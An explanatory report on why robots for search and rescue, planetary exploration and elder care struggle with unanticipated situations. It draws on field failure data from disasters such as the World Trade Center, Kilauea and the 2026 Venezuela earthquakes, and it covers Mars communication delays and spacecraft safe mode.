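# Robots for search and rescue, space exploration and elder care: why deployment depends on handling unanticipated situations

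## What is an unanticipated situation, and why do these three jobs produce so many?

Search-and-rescue robots look for survivors in collapsed buildings, space robots explore other worlds, and care robots help older people at home. All three work in unstructured environments, which nobody has arranged for the robot and whose objects, surfaces and people no designer can fully specify in advance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that a university team spent three days helping to search the ruins in La Guaira after the June earthquakes. The team repaired its snake-shaped robot in the middle of searches and found no survivors. *The Challenge of Autonomy* (Straube, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-week rehearsal for planetary exploration in the Utah desert, where two rovers completed their mission together, but a person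 wearing an exoskeleton took over the larger one in the hardest spots. In Durham, New Hampshire, Brenda Marquis now goes out for groceries while her husband Brian, who has dementia, stays at home with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports no failure there, though while Brenda is out, the person nearest to the robot is Brian, whom it is supposed to look after.

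An unanticipated situation is one that the robot's designers did not prepare for and that its training and plans do not cover. In all three jobs, the practical question is whether robots must get better at handling such situations or people should mostly keep robots out of them.

### Where the surprises come from

Homes may well produce the most unanticipated situations of the three settings, even though they look the tamest. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. An arm movement that never touches the pitcher can still pull it to the floor. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, and only the relation between them is new. The number of possible relations grows much faster than the number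 of objects. A room with 100 objects contains 4,950 pairs, and any pair might be tangled, stacked or leaning.

Changes over time create more unanticipated situations. In another of their thought experiments, a robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it, and is later told to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks the same clean or dirty, so even an excellent camera image would not show whether it still has paint on it. Both cases are hypothetical and show how such a situation can arise, not how often it does. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021), in *Expect the Unexpected*, point out that assistive robots also work among people whose goals, abilities and preferences shift, and conclude that better design will never remove all unexpected failures.

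Unfamiliar conditions are the reason for sending a robot into rubble or to another planet, so it meets many situations that nobody anticipated. A rescue robot is called in when a building no longer matches its floor plan, and a rover is sent to ground that people do not yet know well. Straube and colleagues write that a robot on the Moon or Mars will get into situations where standard procedures do not work. It must then either wait for a person or use its own sensor data to select a suitable action.

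A long list of hazards would be of limited help, because what counts as a hazard depends on the robot. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) gives the example of a wet floor, which is dangerous for a wheeled robot but irrelevant to a small drone. Hazards also depend on how a robot tracks its own position. A camera-based method can fail in glare or in front of a blank wall, while a laser-based method can fail near reflective surfaces. When one robot uses several such components, their weaknesses can combine to cause failures that nobody expected from any of them.

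### Broken parts, large disturbances and gaps in the model

People use the word "failure" for several kinds of trouble that call for different remedies. Sometimes a part breaks, such as a motor or a sensor. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen and fit a spare. Sometimes a familiar disturbance is larger than expected, as when a floor is more slippery than the controller was designed for, and a wider safety margin would have prevented the failure. Sometimes the situation lies entirely outside the robot's model of the world, like the cord around the pitcher handle, and neither a spare part nor a wider margin helps.

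Suppose a robot predicts the result of an action from a list of variables x₁, …, xₙ (positions, weights, friction and so on), each with a range that the designers allowed for. A broken part changes the machine that carries out the action, or puts a false value in the list. An oversized disturbance pushes some xᵢ out of its range. In an unanticipated situation, the result also depends on some y that is not on the list, so the pitcher can fall over the edge even when every xᵢ is within its range.

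Whether a situation is unanticipated does not depend on how rare it is. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes events that challenge a system's boundaries as a form of "model surprise", which it distinguishes from how frequent or probable those events were expected to be. A system's model can include a once-in-a-century flood but omit something as ordinary as a snagged lamp cord.

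A predictable fault can turn into an unanticipated situation. Honig and Oron-Gilad imagine Maggie, aged 85, whose robot assistant is carrying her belongings through a shopping mall when a sensor malfunctions and the robot stops recognising obstacles and people. Sensor failure is among the most predictable faults, but the robot's diagnostic program finds nothing wrong, so neither the robot nor Maggie can tell what caused the problem.

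Many newer robots have no list of variables that an engineer could inspect for gaps. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. It provides only for situations that its training happened to cover. Such models let a robot attempt many more tasks, but Tsai and colleagues warn that they can also lead it into many more dangerous situations unless its safeguards are equally broad.

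### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is maintaining performance under the kinds of disturbance the design allowed for. Resilience is recovering from a disruption and continuing to function acceptably, even when the design did not allow for that disruption. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction, in which a robust system withstands bounded disturbances without changing its structure, while a resilient one reorganises itself to cope with unknown, unmodelled disturbances. The paper is about teams of robots, and suggests that only networks of agents may be able to achieve resilience. However, a single robot with people around it is also a network of sorts.

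Control theory partly explains why designers can't simply make a robot more robust. Prorok and colleagues note that in a linear feedback loop, any attempt to reduce error over one range of frequencies increases it over another, so a controller tuned hard against the disturbances its designers expect handles some others worse. This is a theorem for linear loops under fairly mild conditions. Applying it to a whole rover or care robot is an analogy, but a plausible one, since money and weight devoted to expected problems are not available for unexpected ones.

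Not everyone uses the words this way. *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* (2020) treats robustness as one ingredient of resilience, alongside redundancy and resourcefulness, and extends it to unpredictable situations. Woods (2015) sorted the uses of "resilience" into four: rebound, or the return to normal after a shock; a synonym for robustness; graceful extensibility, or a system's ability to stretch at the edge of its competence instead of collapsing; and sustained adaptability, or staying ready to adapt as surprises continue.

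If a snake robot jams in rubble, rebound means wriggling free and continuing as before. Robustness means having a body slippery and strong enough not to jam. Graceful extensibility might mean leaving the robot where it is stuck and using its camera as a fixed lookout. Sustained adaptability depends more on the team than on the robot. The team needs spare parts, someone who can fit them, and a habit of rebuilding the robot after each disaster based on what went wrong.

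The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, a rapid fall in performance once events push a system past its boundary. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because someone nearby keeps adapting to make up for the system's shortcomings, which hides them. The argument draws on cases from settings such as hospitals, battlefields and large computer systems, so applying it to robots is an extrapolation, but it fits La Guaira fairly well. One team member there, Darwin Mick, both drove the snake robot and repaired it during searches, so anyone who saw only its pictures would have thought the robot more dependable than it was.

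Two narrower terms describe what a robot does once something has gone wrong. Recovery is returning from a failed or disturbed state to one from which the task can continue. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a person interfering while a humanoid tries to turn a door handle. The software should notice that the task is not going to plan, then repeat the action, vary the grasp, or abandon the mission and do something else. Repeating the action and varying the grasp are recovery, since the plan is still to turn the handle. Improvisation is reaching a goal by using objects or actions in a new way when no known plan works. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to tighten a screw, finds the screwdriver missing and uses a coin.

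### Normal and off-normal events

In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Robin Murphy divides robot use into normal events and off-normal ones, which depart from routine because of an emergency or because something is new. An emergency is a situation that the responsible authority has declared time-critical, so a hurricane counts but a hospital emergency room does not. An emergency need not involve anything new. In the Fukushima nuclear accident, ground robots opened doors and looked around much as they do for bomb squads, though far more was at stake.

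Novelty can come from five sources. Murphy's team encountered four of them during a drone survey at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii on the night of May 14, 2018.

| What can change | What that covers | Kilauea, night of May 14, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Platform, payload, software | Changed: a new thermal sensor |
| The mission | Its objective, tasks or workflow | Unchanged: a routine survey |
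| The robot's surroundings | The space in which the robot works | Changed: darkness, a small landing zone, power lines that were hard to see |
| The people | Who they are, their roles, skills and condition | Changed: the pilot had not flown this model for over a month |
| The people's surroundings | The place from which they work | Changed: gas masks, darkness, noisy explosions |

The drone had a fault on its first flight, so the crew landed and fixed it. On the second flight, electromagnetic interference disrupted the compass and inertial sensors, and the drone began to change direction at random. The pilot had to work harder to navigate, but the crew finished the survey.

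A careful crew could have listed all four changes before take-off. The interference is different in kind and is not counted among them. The taxonomy therefore does not single out unanticipated situations, but it does help show how little attention a crew has to spare when one arises. Murphy uses it in a similar way. Each change can demand more of people's attention, while lost sleep and worry in an emergency leave them with less to give, and errors become likely when the two coincide. The scheme would also apply to a home with little adjustment. For example, a software update would change the robot, and a stand-in carer who had never seen it would change the people involved.

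### How the three jobs differ

When a robot gets into difficulty, a person can often control it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, write that remotely commanded robots lack the autonomy and adaptability of true AI agents. That is a fair description of the robots, but it leaves out the operator's ability to adapt. The communication link is more often the problem. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and Straube and colleagues judge that controlling a complex operation there remotely is almost impossible.

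A robot can also stop, provided it has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without making matters worse. Cutting the power usually puts a factory arm in a safe state. A humanoid would collapse without power, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) rules that out and specifies standing still in balance as the safe state. Stopping safely is harder when the robot is holding something or somebody. *ARC-2* (2026) sets out a procedure for withdrawing control from an autonomous system in stages, under which a robot that is moving a patient first returns the patient to a supported position. A breach of a hard safety limit may still require an immediate stop.

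Rescuers also have little time. *Search and Rescue*, an old project page from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, puts the chance of finding anyone alive at nearly zero after 48 hours. That is a rule of thumb, but the earthquakes in Venezuela struck on June 24 and the robot team's three days began on June 30, so we can infer very little about the robot from the lack of survivors. The team could still establish that nobody was trapped at a site, which helped the crews and reassured relatives.

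The table gives the typical case for each job.

| | Search and rescue | Space exploration | Elder care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can help | Operators and rescue crews on site | Controllers on Earth, by radio only | The older person, relatives, the maker's support staff |
| How fast help comes | Within minutes, unless the robot is deep in rubble | Minutes to hours for a command; no repair by hand | Seconds with a carer in the room, perhaps hours without one |
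| Is there a safe state? | Usually for a ground robot; a drone must land first | Usually for a parked rover with power; not during a landing | Often not while the robot holds a person or a load |
| What a failure costs | Search time, sometimes the robot | The mission, or part of its science | Injury, a missed medicine, a stranded user |
| Whom it harms | Trapped people, then responders | Nobody directly, if there is no crew | The user, who may be unable to get out of the way |

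A rover on Mars is far from help, but when something goes wrong it can usually stay still while people on Earth decide what to do. A care robot may have no time to consult people, even though they are close by. O'Brien notes that a humanoid that trips and falls is a physical danger to someone with limited mobility, and no support line can respond quickly enough. When Maggie's robot breaks down in the mall, nothing is urgent, but she can neither carry it home nor leave it there. "Resilience" therefore means rather different things in the three jobs, and evidence from one applies only partly to the others.

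### Where people want robots

The public also views the three jobs differently. Straube and colleagues report a survey in which people in the German city of Bremen chose from a list the areas where robots should have priority and the areas where nobody should use them. Space and deep-sea exploration came mostly second and third among the priorities, and search and rescue also ranked high. Neither space nor the deep sea appeared among the unwanted areas, but respondents found robots in human care hard to imagine. Only 20 percent took a negative view of robots and AI in general, but no more than a third or a quarter thought them reliable. Straube and colleagues suggest that attitudes differ by area because space is remote from people's daily lives, whereas everyone has personal associations with care at home.

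The survey reached only 216 adults and dates from late 2019. Half of the participants were volunteers, and only 2.5 percent of the people drawn from the population register took part. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* cites a representative survey that found more support. Three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, 65 percent approved of one that helps a person up after a fall, and half accepted help with going to the toilet. However, the question concerned a "hypothetically technically mature robot", so it assumed the technical maturity that most people in Bremen doubted. Some of the resistance to care robots is therefore probably due to concern that they will go wrong. Reminders, the most popular of these tasks, are much of what Robbie does for Brian Marquis. The University of New Hampshire, whose laboratory runs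 the Marquis project, is testing its dementia-care robot in homes, as UNH (2026) reported in September.

### The claim and its rival

Sarathy and Scheutz argued in 2017 that robots for space exploration, search and rescue, and home and elder care need resourcefulness and creativity to become more robust, resilient and autonomous. They wrote that existing tests of machine intelligence do not measure resourcefulness or creativity, referring to the Turing test and its descendants as well as task contests such as the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which robots turned valves, opened doors and cleared debris. They proposed instead giving a robot a problem that it is physically capable of solving but cannot solve with its present knowledge.

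The sentence makes two claims, one about jobs and one about tests, and either could be true without the other. The claim about tests is easy to check against the tests of the time. The support for the claim about jobs comes from constructed examples (the screw and the coin, and a block that the robot must move without touching it). A record of real robots that failed because they weren't resourceful would be stronger support. The rival view is that designers should keep the tasks narrow and people in charge, so that a robot seldom needs to be resourceful. Murphy comes close to this view, writing that many missions exist to give people "remote presence, not taskable agency", so that no advance in autonomy would remove the human.

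## How do search-and-rescue robots fail in real disasters?

On the evening of June 24, 2026, two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, asked Grok, X's AI tool, who could help. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Mon Valley Independent, 2026) reports that Grok found a 2017 article about Carnegie Mellon's snake robot, and Gonzalez emailed Howie Choset, whose laboratory designed it. Within 24 hours his team was in Miami with its robots, waiting for a flight. *Kako su robotske zmije tražile preživele u Venezueli* (Živković, 2026) reports that US marines and the Red Cross helped the team reach La Guaira despite strict flight restrictions. The search began six days after the earthquakes.

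The delay probably mattered more than the equipment failures. Carnegie Mellon University mentions those failures without listing them, and stresses how much depended on logistics, power, communications and transport. The robot needed a driver throughout, and rescue workers and residents looked at its pictures as it moved.

After 53 hours of continuous work, rescuers freed a security guard who had survived under the rubble for eight days, according to *Inside the USAR response to Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026), by the firefighters' union IAFF. The union also credits a search team from Virginia with saving 14 people. Such teams usually start with dogs, then narrow the search with listening devices and cameras. Rescuers found one woman because local people had heard her voice. Neighbours pulled out the overwhelming majority of survivors rescued in the first hours, according to Northeastern University's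 *Venezuela Earthquakes*.

The robot team started late, but that is not the only reason to read little into its failure to find anyone. According to slides by Murphy (2010), a New York team of 82 people found six survivors in eight days after the Haiti earthquake, or about one for every 110 person-days. Carnegie Mellon names four people who went to Venezuela for three days, which comes to 12 person-days. At the Haitian rate, they would have expected to find about a tenth of a survivor. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that even a flawless robot would probably have found no one. The slides also give an estimate that 80 percent of survivors are on the surface or only lightly trapped, and a robot that crawls into deep gaps can do little for them.

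NSF's *Robots to the rescue*, written after floods in Texas in 2015, stated that robots had not yet saved any lives in disasters. Since then, drones made by Xtend have reportedly helped Los Topos, a Mexican rescue group, free a man trapped between a roof and a collapsed wall 72 hours after the earthquakes in Venezuela. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* relies on unnamed "local reports" and information from the company, and the claim has not been independently confirmed. One operator controlled two types of drone, one for outdoor areas and the other for rooms and stairwells.

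Other crews used drones alongside older methods. When a family said they had heard a trapped boy, Spanish rescuers checked the rubble with a thermal drone and dogs (El Deber, *Rescatistas despliegan drones y perros para evaluar el rescate de un niño*, 2026). In October, three drones were still helping the search for victims in La Guaira by marking 2,500 points in the rubble (León, *Sistema de drones apoya con la búsqueda de víctimas en La Guaira*, 2026).

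### Mexico City, 2017

Choset's laboratory had a similar experience nine years earlier, after the September 19, 2017 earthquake in Mexico City. Carnegie Mellon University's *Multi-jointed rescue robot gets first experience In live disaster* (2017) reported that the snake robot made two passes through a collapsed apartment building and found no survivors. Matt Travers, who operated it, told IEEE Spectrum (2017) that his team spent a Friday, Saturday and Sunday with the same Red Cross workers, who used their own listening equipment twice and the robot once. Permission requirements and safety concerns kept almost everyone off the sites, regardless of their equipment.

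Travers thought the robot performed well, but its camera was the wrong sensor for much of the job. Once on site, Travers saw that rescuers relied mainly on dogs and microphones, because smell and sound pass through concrete much better than light. The rescuers most wanted a microphone and a speaker added to the robot. A reliability engineer might have counted no failures that weekend, even though the robot lacked the sensor its users valued most.

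Rescuers still seldom use ground robots. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, Murphy could document only one ground-robot mission and had heard of a second (Texas A&M, 2021). One drone team flew 169 missions there in less than two weeks.

### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Murphy (2004) reports in *Trial by Fire* that over the next ten days, rescuers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those calls, to search eight gaps in the rubble. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes and 44 seconds in each gap. During one 12-hour shift, the crew searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting. The robots found several sets of human remains but no survivors.

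People drove all of the robots by remote control because, according to Murphy, the rubble was more complex than expected, the sensors were limited and rescuers did not trust autonomy. The models that went into the rubble also had no interface through which a computer could steer them. Murphy's university had once built one for its shoebox-sized Inuktun robots, but it had broken and nobody had replaced it. The more advanced Packbot carried a computer but had no software for autonomous control. Its predecessor had software that could detect a flip and right the robot, but it was hard to move to the Packbot.

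The gaps were in some ways easier for robots than those in an ordinary rubble pile, but much harder than the standard test course for rescue robots. Fire had destroyed the carpets and furniture that usually obstruct robots, and the steel towers left no large chunks of concrete. But paper filled most of the gaps, and robots sank into it. On average, something covered the camera for 18 percent of a run. The rubble was so hot that thermal cameras could not have picked out a survivor's body heat. Heat probably softened a rubber track that came off one robot. On another robot, a quarter-inch piece of metal jammed in an eighth-inch space beside the track.

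The crew that searched for 13 minutes had two robots, and both broke down in the same gap. Two people went back to the convention centre where the teams were based, fetched a spare robot and used its parts to repair the other two.

The tether that carried power and commands to the Inuktun robots was both a nuisance and a help. A second person had to pull it about once a minute to stop it tangling, but also used it to help the robot over obstacles or deeper into the rubble, on average more than nine times a run.

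The Solem was the only wireless robot the crews used in the rubble during those ten days, and they lost it. When it flipped over, the crew turned it upright by pulling on its safety rope. Its radio link was intermittent for a total of 1 minute and 40 seconds, then failed completely seven minutes into the run, while the robot was on its way back and probably within 40 feet of the entrance. The crew pulled on the rope again, but it broke, and nobody recovered the robot. Operators later switched to steel cables.

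People watching the video also missed things. One robot's video showed three sets of remains, but the rescuers on site identified only a torso, even after many of them had watched the recording repeatedly. Firefighters in Tampa later reviewed the tape and noticed a head and a hand. Experienced operators spent roughly a tenth of their driving time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera automatically cancelled out the change. They told researchers they were trying anything that might give them a better view.

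### How often the robots broke down

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, collected 44 representative examples of failure from 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and urban military operations. The mean operating time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. This figure depends on what counts as a failure. A strict definition would include a track that comes off and takes two minutes to refit, while a looser one might include only faults that end the mission. Six hours is half of a rescuer's 12-hour shift, though a rescue robot spends most of a shift on standby.

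The most common sources of physical failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts that move or act, such as tracks, motors and grippers. It is less clear which of the two causes more failures. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) reports that effectors caused 50 percent of the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54 percent in another. Other frequent problems were bodies designed for a narrow range of conditions, short radio range in cities and too little bandwidth for video.

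Carlson divided human failures into mistakes and slips, and found that slips were more common. An operator makes a mistake by choosing the wrong action, like the drivers who kept adjusting their headlights. A slip is the right action carried out badly, such as oversteering into a wall.

In two of the source studies, people could fix two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94 percent of failures halted the robot's task until someone had repaired it. These figures come from different robots and can't be combined, but they suggest that a broken robot often needed a person with a few tools and parts. A robot ten metres inside a collapsed building is hard to repair unless it has a cable strong enough to pull it out.

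These numbers are old, and the 44 cases were examples rather than a random sample. The 2005 paper covers ten studies and 15 robot models. One study came from the World Trade Center, one followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests run from Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. One field study recorded 35 failures in 32 days. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) also gives the range of 6 to 20 hours, but the three papers come from the same group and probably share much of their data, so they should count as one finding about robots built around the turn of the century.

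### What "half of failures were human error" means

Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* examines the use of ground, aerial and marine robots at 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). In the Emergency Management interview *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, she said the data contained 13 terminal robot failures, which forced crews to abandon the mission. Human error caused about 51 percent of them.

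The percentage is therefore a share of 13 failures, so it doesn't show how often operators cause missions to fail. It is also approximate, since seven failures out of 13 would be 54 percent and six would be 46 percent. Reclassifying one failure would change the percentage by almost eight points, so the figure can't be more precise than "about half."

Murphy put much of the blame on designers. When she analysed the errors, she found that the interface had not given the operator the information needed to make a better decision. The cameras on the World Trade Center robots, for example, showed nothing to the side, so the robots often got stuck against obstacles just out of view. More training would not have helped the drivers see these obstacles, even though getting stuck was in a sense a driving error.

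Adding a second person may help. In experiments that Murphy cites, two responders using one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. Her work after Hurricane Katrina led her to recommend three people for each drone: one to fly it, one to look at the pictures and one to watch for danger.

### Kilauea and Hurricane Michael, 2018

Murphy's team could watch errors develop during two deployments in 2018. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, five pilots made 44 flights between May 14 and May 19, after long journeys from the mainland. On the first night they dealt with the electromagnetic interference described earlier. On the night of May 16 they flew a routine mapping job at a site they had already covered, but the drone did not record the images correctly. They repeated the flight and got the same result. Before the third flight they checked each step of the setup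 in more detail, and the drone recorded everything. Murphy presumes that the pilot or the data manager made a mistake, but allows that the software may have been at fault.

The next day, another drone hovered instead of climbing and taking pictures. The pilot eventually found that an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland was still in the settings. After the pilot changed the limit, the program worked.

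Murphy attributes both problems to lack of sleep, reasoning that nothing else had changed. That is plausible for the mapping flights but less convincing for the altitude limit. A well-rested pilot could also have overlooked an old setting, and the software evidently did not make clear why the drone would not climb. The designer deserves much of the blame by the standard Murphy applied to the 13 terminal failures.

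Hurricane Michael reached Florida on October 10 of the same year. Six squads flew 80 drone flights over four days, mostly in daylight and on a predictable schedule. Several squads mislabelled their data, and the data manager corrected the labels. In a more serious error, a squad set its drone to map a region that overlapped the region of a squad working in an adjoining area. By coincidence, their starting points brought both drones into the overlap at the same time and altitude. One squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and broke off its mission. It is unclear whether the other squad noticed.

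The paper's abstract calls the errors at Michael minor and those at Kilauea more notable. But the near-collision, which involved two properly working drones and crews with a steadier routine, was arguably the most dangerous error in either deployment.

### Hurricane Ian, 2022

In a later study, *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres reviewed the logs of 34 drone missions that squads flew over four days after Hurricane Ian struck Florida. They counted 51 human errors. Only three missions were free of error, and four produced no usable data.

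The errors were less serious than the total suggests. On 27 missions the squads handed over data in the wrong format, often only because the file names were wrong, which delayed its delivery to the people planning the response. None of the errors that the study found endangered an aircraft. But the logs would not have captured most errors made in the air, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

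In three of the four lost missions, a software bug tilted the camera away from the ground while the drone was flying itself along a mapping route. The drone followed the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless. The tilt was clearly visible on the pilot's display, but none of the three pilots noticed it. Each of these missions lost a day of data on a large area that mattered to the incident commanders. Murphy and colleagues worry that pilots trusted the whole system because the navigation was working. On the fourth mission, the squad forgot to switch on recording and then overlooked the missing data in its check after landing.

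The study classifies all four lost missions as human error, because the three squads hit by the bug could have flown again with different software. Someone else could reasonably classify those three as software failures, leaving one mission lost to human error. The share of failures attributed to human error depends heavily on whether the person counting looks at the last chance to prevent the loss or the first thing that went wrong.

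Murphy and colleagues suspect that the problem came from fatigue and from squads' habit of falling back on their own agency's procedures. Training does not seem to have been the main problem, since every squad had practised the procedures or deployed within the previous 12 months, and each carried a written reminder of the required format. The researchers suggest that software to help crews configure a drone and remind them of the mission's requirements might be more useful than further autonomy in flight.

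### Three German deployments

*Lessons from robot‐assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center* (Surmann, Daun and colleagues) describes three missions by a task force of researchers and firefighters. In February 2021 the task force had to survey a burnt-out factory in Berlin. Contaminated water covered the floor, which ruled out ground robots. The team measured the roof openings on a 3D model and concluded a drone would fit. When the pilots got there, they found the fire had bent the metal hatches and narrowed the gaps.

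The team, rather than the robots, improvised two ways around the problem. A drone inside the hall could not point its camera upwards to find the exit, so a second drone hovered over the opening and gave the pilots an outside view. Where no drone could get in, the team hung a panoramic camera on a thin rope from a drone, lowered it through the roof and recorded 20 minutes of video.

After the floods in Erftstadt that July, the task force left its ground robot and its larger drone unused because responders on site had no experience with them. The mission commander struggled to judge whether a robot would help or get in the way. The team did use its small drones, and by comparing elevation models from consecutive days it found that the water had dropped by about 40 centimetres. The drop raised the risk of further collapse, so emergency crews moved back 100 metres.

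In a burnt apartment building in Essen in February 2022, a tracked robot climbed stairs and squeezed past a jammed door, but its tracks dug into loose ground when it turned. Reinforced concrete weakened its Wi-Fi, which was good enough only about 70 percent of the time. When the connection dropped, the driver lost the most helpful aids, such as a live three-dimensional view of the robot in its surroundings. A separate radio link was more reliable for control. The robot could drive itself between waypoints, but the team did not use that function because it doubted the control system would handle loose ground.

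### What better autonomy would remove

The failures in these deployments fall into six groups by cause, although many had more than one cause. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on the cases above.

| Cause | Example | What better autonomy could remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Sinking into paper; tracks digging in | Poor choices of route, speed or climbing movement | Gaps that are too small; ground that gives way |
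| Communications | The Solem's lost radio link | Being stranded when the link fails | The need to get pictures and messages out |
| Perception | Overlooked remains; obstacles beside the robot | Some missed victims and unseen obstacles | A covered lens; people no camera can see |
| Hardware | Jammed and lost tracks | Some breakages from rough driving | The repair itself |
| Operator | An old altitude limit; recording left off | Many slips and errors of setup | Wrong instructions; failure to supervise |
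| Organisation | Late arrival; overlapping search areas | Some clashes between flight plans | Access, transport, training and trust |

Communications failures are the strongest argument for autonomy. In 2001 the Solem could hardly have found its own way out, since it had no onboard computer and the rough ground made its distance readings worthless. The robot in Essen could map its surroundings as it went, which makes a return without radio contact much more realistic. But the team's caution over loose ground shows that, at least in 2022, such terrain could still stop a robot that knew the route back.

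Terrain often limits robots in ways that more intelligence would not change. At the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, the robot could barely fit through the borehole, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*. Murphy told UST Media that a snake robot that moves by pushing against walls is useless in an open space. Goering (2026) notes in *Saving lives during Venezuela's twin earthquake catastrophe* that many of the buildings in Venezuela were prone to pancake collapse. In such a collapse, the floors fall flat on one another, which can leave few gaps for a robot to enter.

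Perception has probably changed the most since the early deployments. Murphy's 2004 judgement that computer vision was nowhere near human ability is far out of date. During the 2015 floods in Texas, one 20-minute drone flight produced about 800 photographs. Each took a person at least a minute to inspect, for a total of more than 13 hours. Computer vision software that picks out the most promising images would save much of that time without having to control the drone.

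Autonomy tends to change operators' errors rather than eliminate them. At Hurricane Ian, 23 of the errors that did not end a mission occurred in manual flight and 23 in autonomous flight. An automatic check for a tilted camera would have caught the bug that ruined three missions, but only if a designer had thought to include one. Murphy also argues against reserving autonomy for exhausted crews, because they may not trust it when it takes over and supervising it could tire them further. She also asks why anyone would use autonomy only in emergencies if it is good enough to replace a person in one. During Hurricane Harvey, a manufacturer issued a compulsory update that introduced a dangerous bug.

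Organisational failures would mostly remain even with better navigation software, which would not have put the Carnegie Mellon team on an earlier flight or given the commander in Erftstadt more experience with robots. Better reliability might help indirectly. *The future of rescue robotics* (Nosengo, 2019) reports on a review whose researchers interviewed seven rescue experts from five countries. Robustness and ease of use were the main factors in deciding whether to adopt a robot, and the experts wanted tools to support them rather than autonomous systems to replace them.

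These cases give only modest support to the claim that rescue robots need to be resourceful themselves. In most of them, people nearby improvised by hanging a camera from a rope, taking parts from a spare robot or hauling on a tether. The Solem is the main exception. After its radio failed and its rope broke, nobody could do anything more for it, and it had no way to help itself.

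## How have space robots survived problems nobody planned for?

Rescuers at the World Trade Center lost the Solem because nobody could reach it after its rope broke. Nobody can reach a robot on Mars either, but engineers have recovered several from serious failures because a parked rover can usually wait for days or months while they work on the problem. They mostly failed when the robot could not wait or when the ground itself was the problem.

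### What the signal delay rules out

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* gives the distance between Earth and Mars as 55.7 million to 401.3 million kilometres. The average is about 225 million, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs NASA's Mars rovers.

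| | Distance | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance driven in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 55.7 million km | 3.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 10 m |
| Average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 39 m |
| Farthest | 401.3 million km | 22.3 minutes | 44.6 minutes | 69 m |

The last column assumes a speed of 92.67 metres per hour, the Perseverance rover's average when it steers itself (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*). If a driver on Earth saw a boulder in a picture and immediately ordered the rover to stop, the rover would travel the distance in that column between taking the picture and receiving the order. Drivers therefore cannot steer by joystick and instead send a route of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

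The wait to communicate with a rover is often much longer than the signal delay. A rover sleeps at night to save power, and can't receive signals directly from Earth when Earth is below the horizon. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculate in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun for about 12 days on average, and within 3 degrees for about 20. Controllers normally stop the robots' activities during this period. A relay spacecraft far ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could pass signals around the Sun, but would add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

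### How fault protection and safe mode work

Fault protection is the set of onboard checks and automatic responses that keep a spacecraft running until people can help. The most drastic response is safe mode, in which the spacecraft does little except stay powered, stay warm and receive commands.

The process starts when software or a separate circuit detects a serious problem, such as a low battery, an overheated part, a program that has stopped responding, or too long a gap since the last command from Earth. The spacecraft then stops its planned activities and switches off whatever it can do without, mainly the science instruments and the motors. It keeps essential heaters running and switches to an antenna that doesn't need to be aimed precisely but carries little data. On the Spirit rover, which landed in 2004, the fault settings cut transmissions to Earth to 10 bits per second, according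 to Reeves and Neilson in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. At that rate, a thousand characters of plain text take more than 13 minutes to send.

Engineers on Earth then work out what happened from whatever data arrive, including when the spacecraft tries to make contact. They try to reproduce the fault on a replica, send a few commands to test each theory, and turn systems back on gradually. When Spirit's computer restarted unexpectedly in 2009, the rover entered a mode in which it managed its own power and temperature. JPL reported that this let the team proceed cautiously while investigating.

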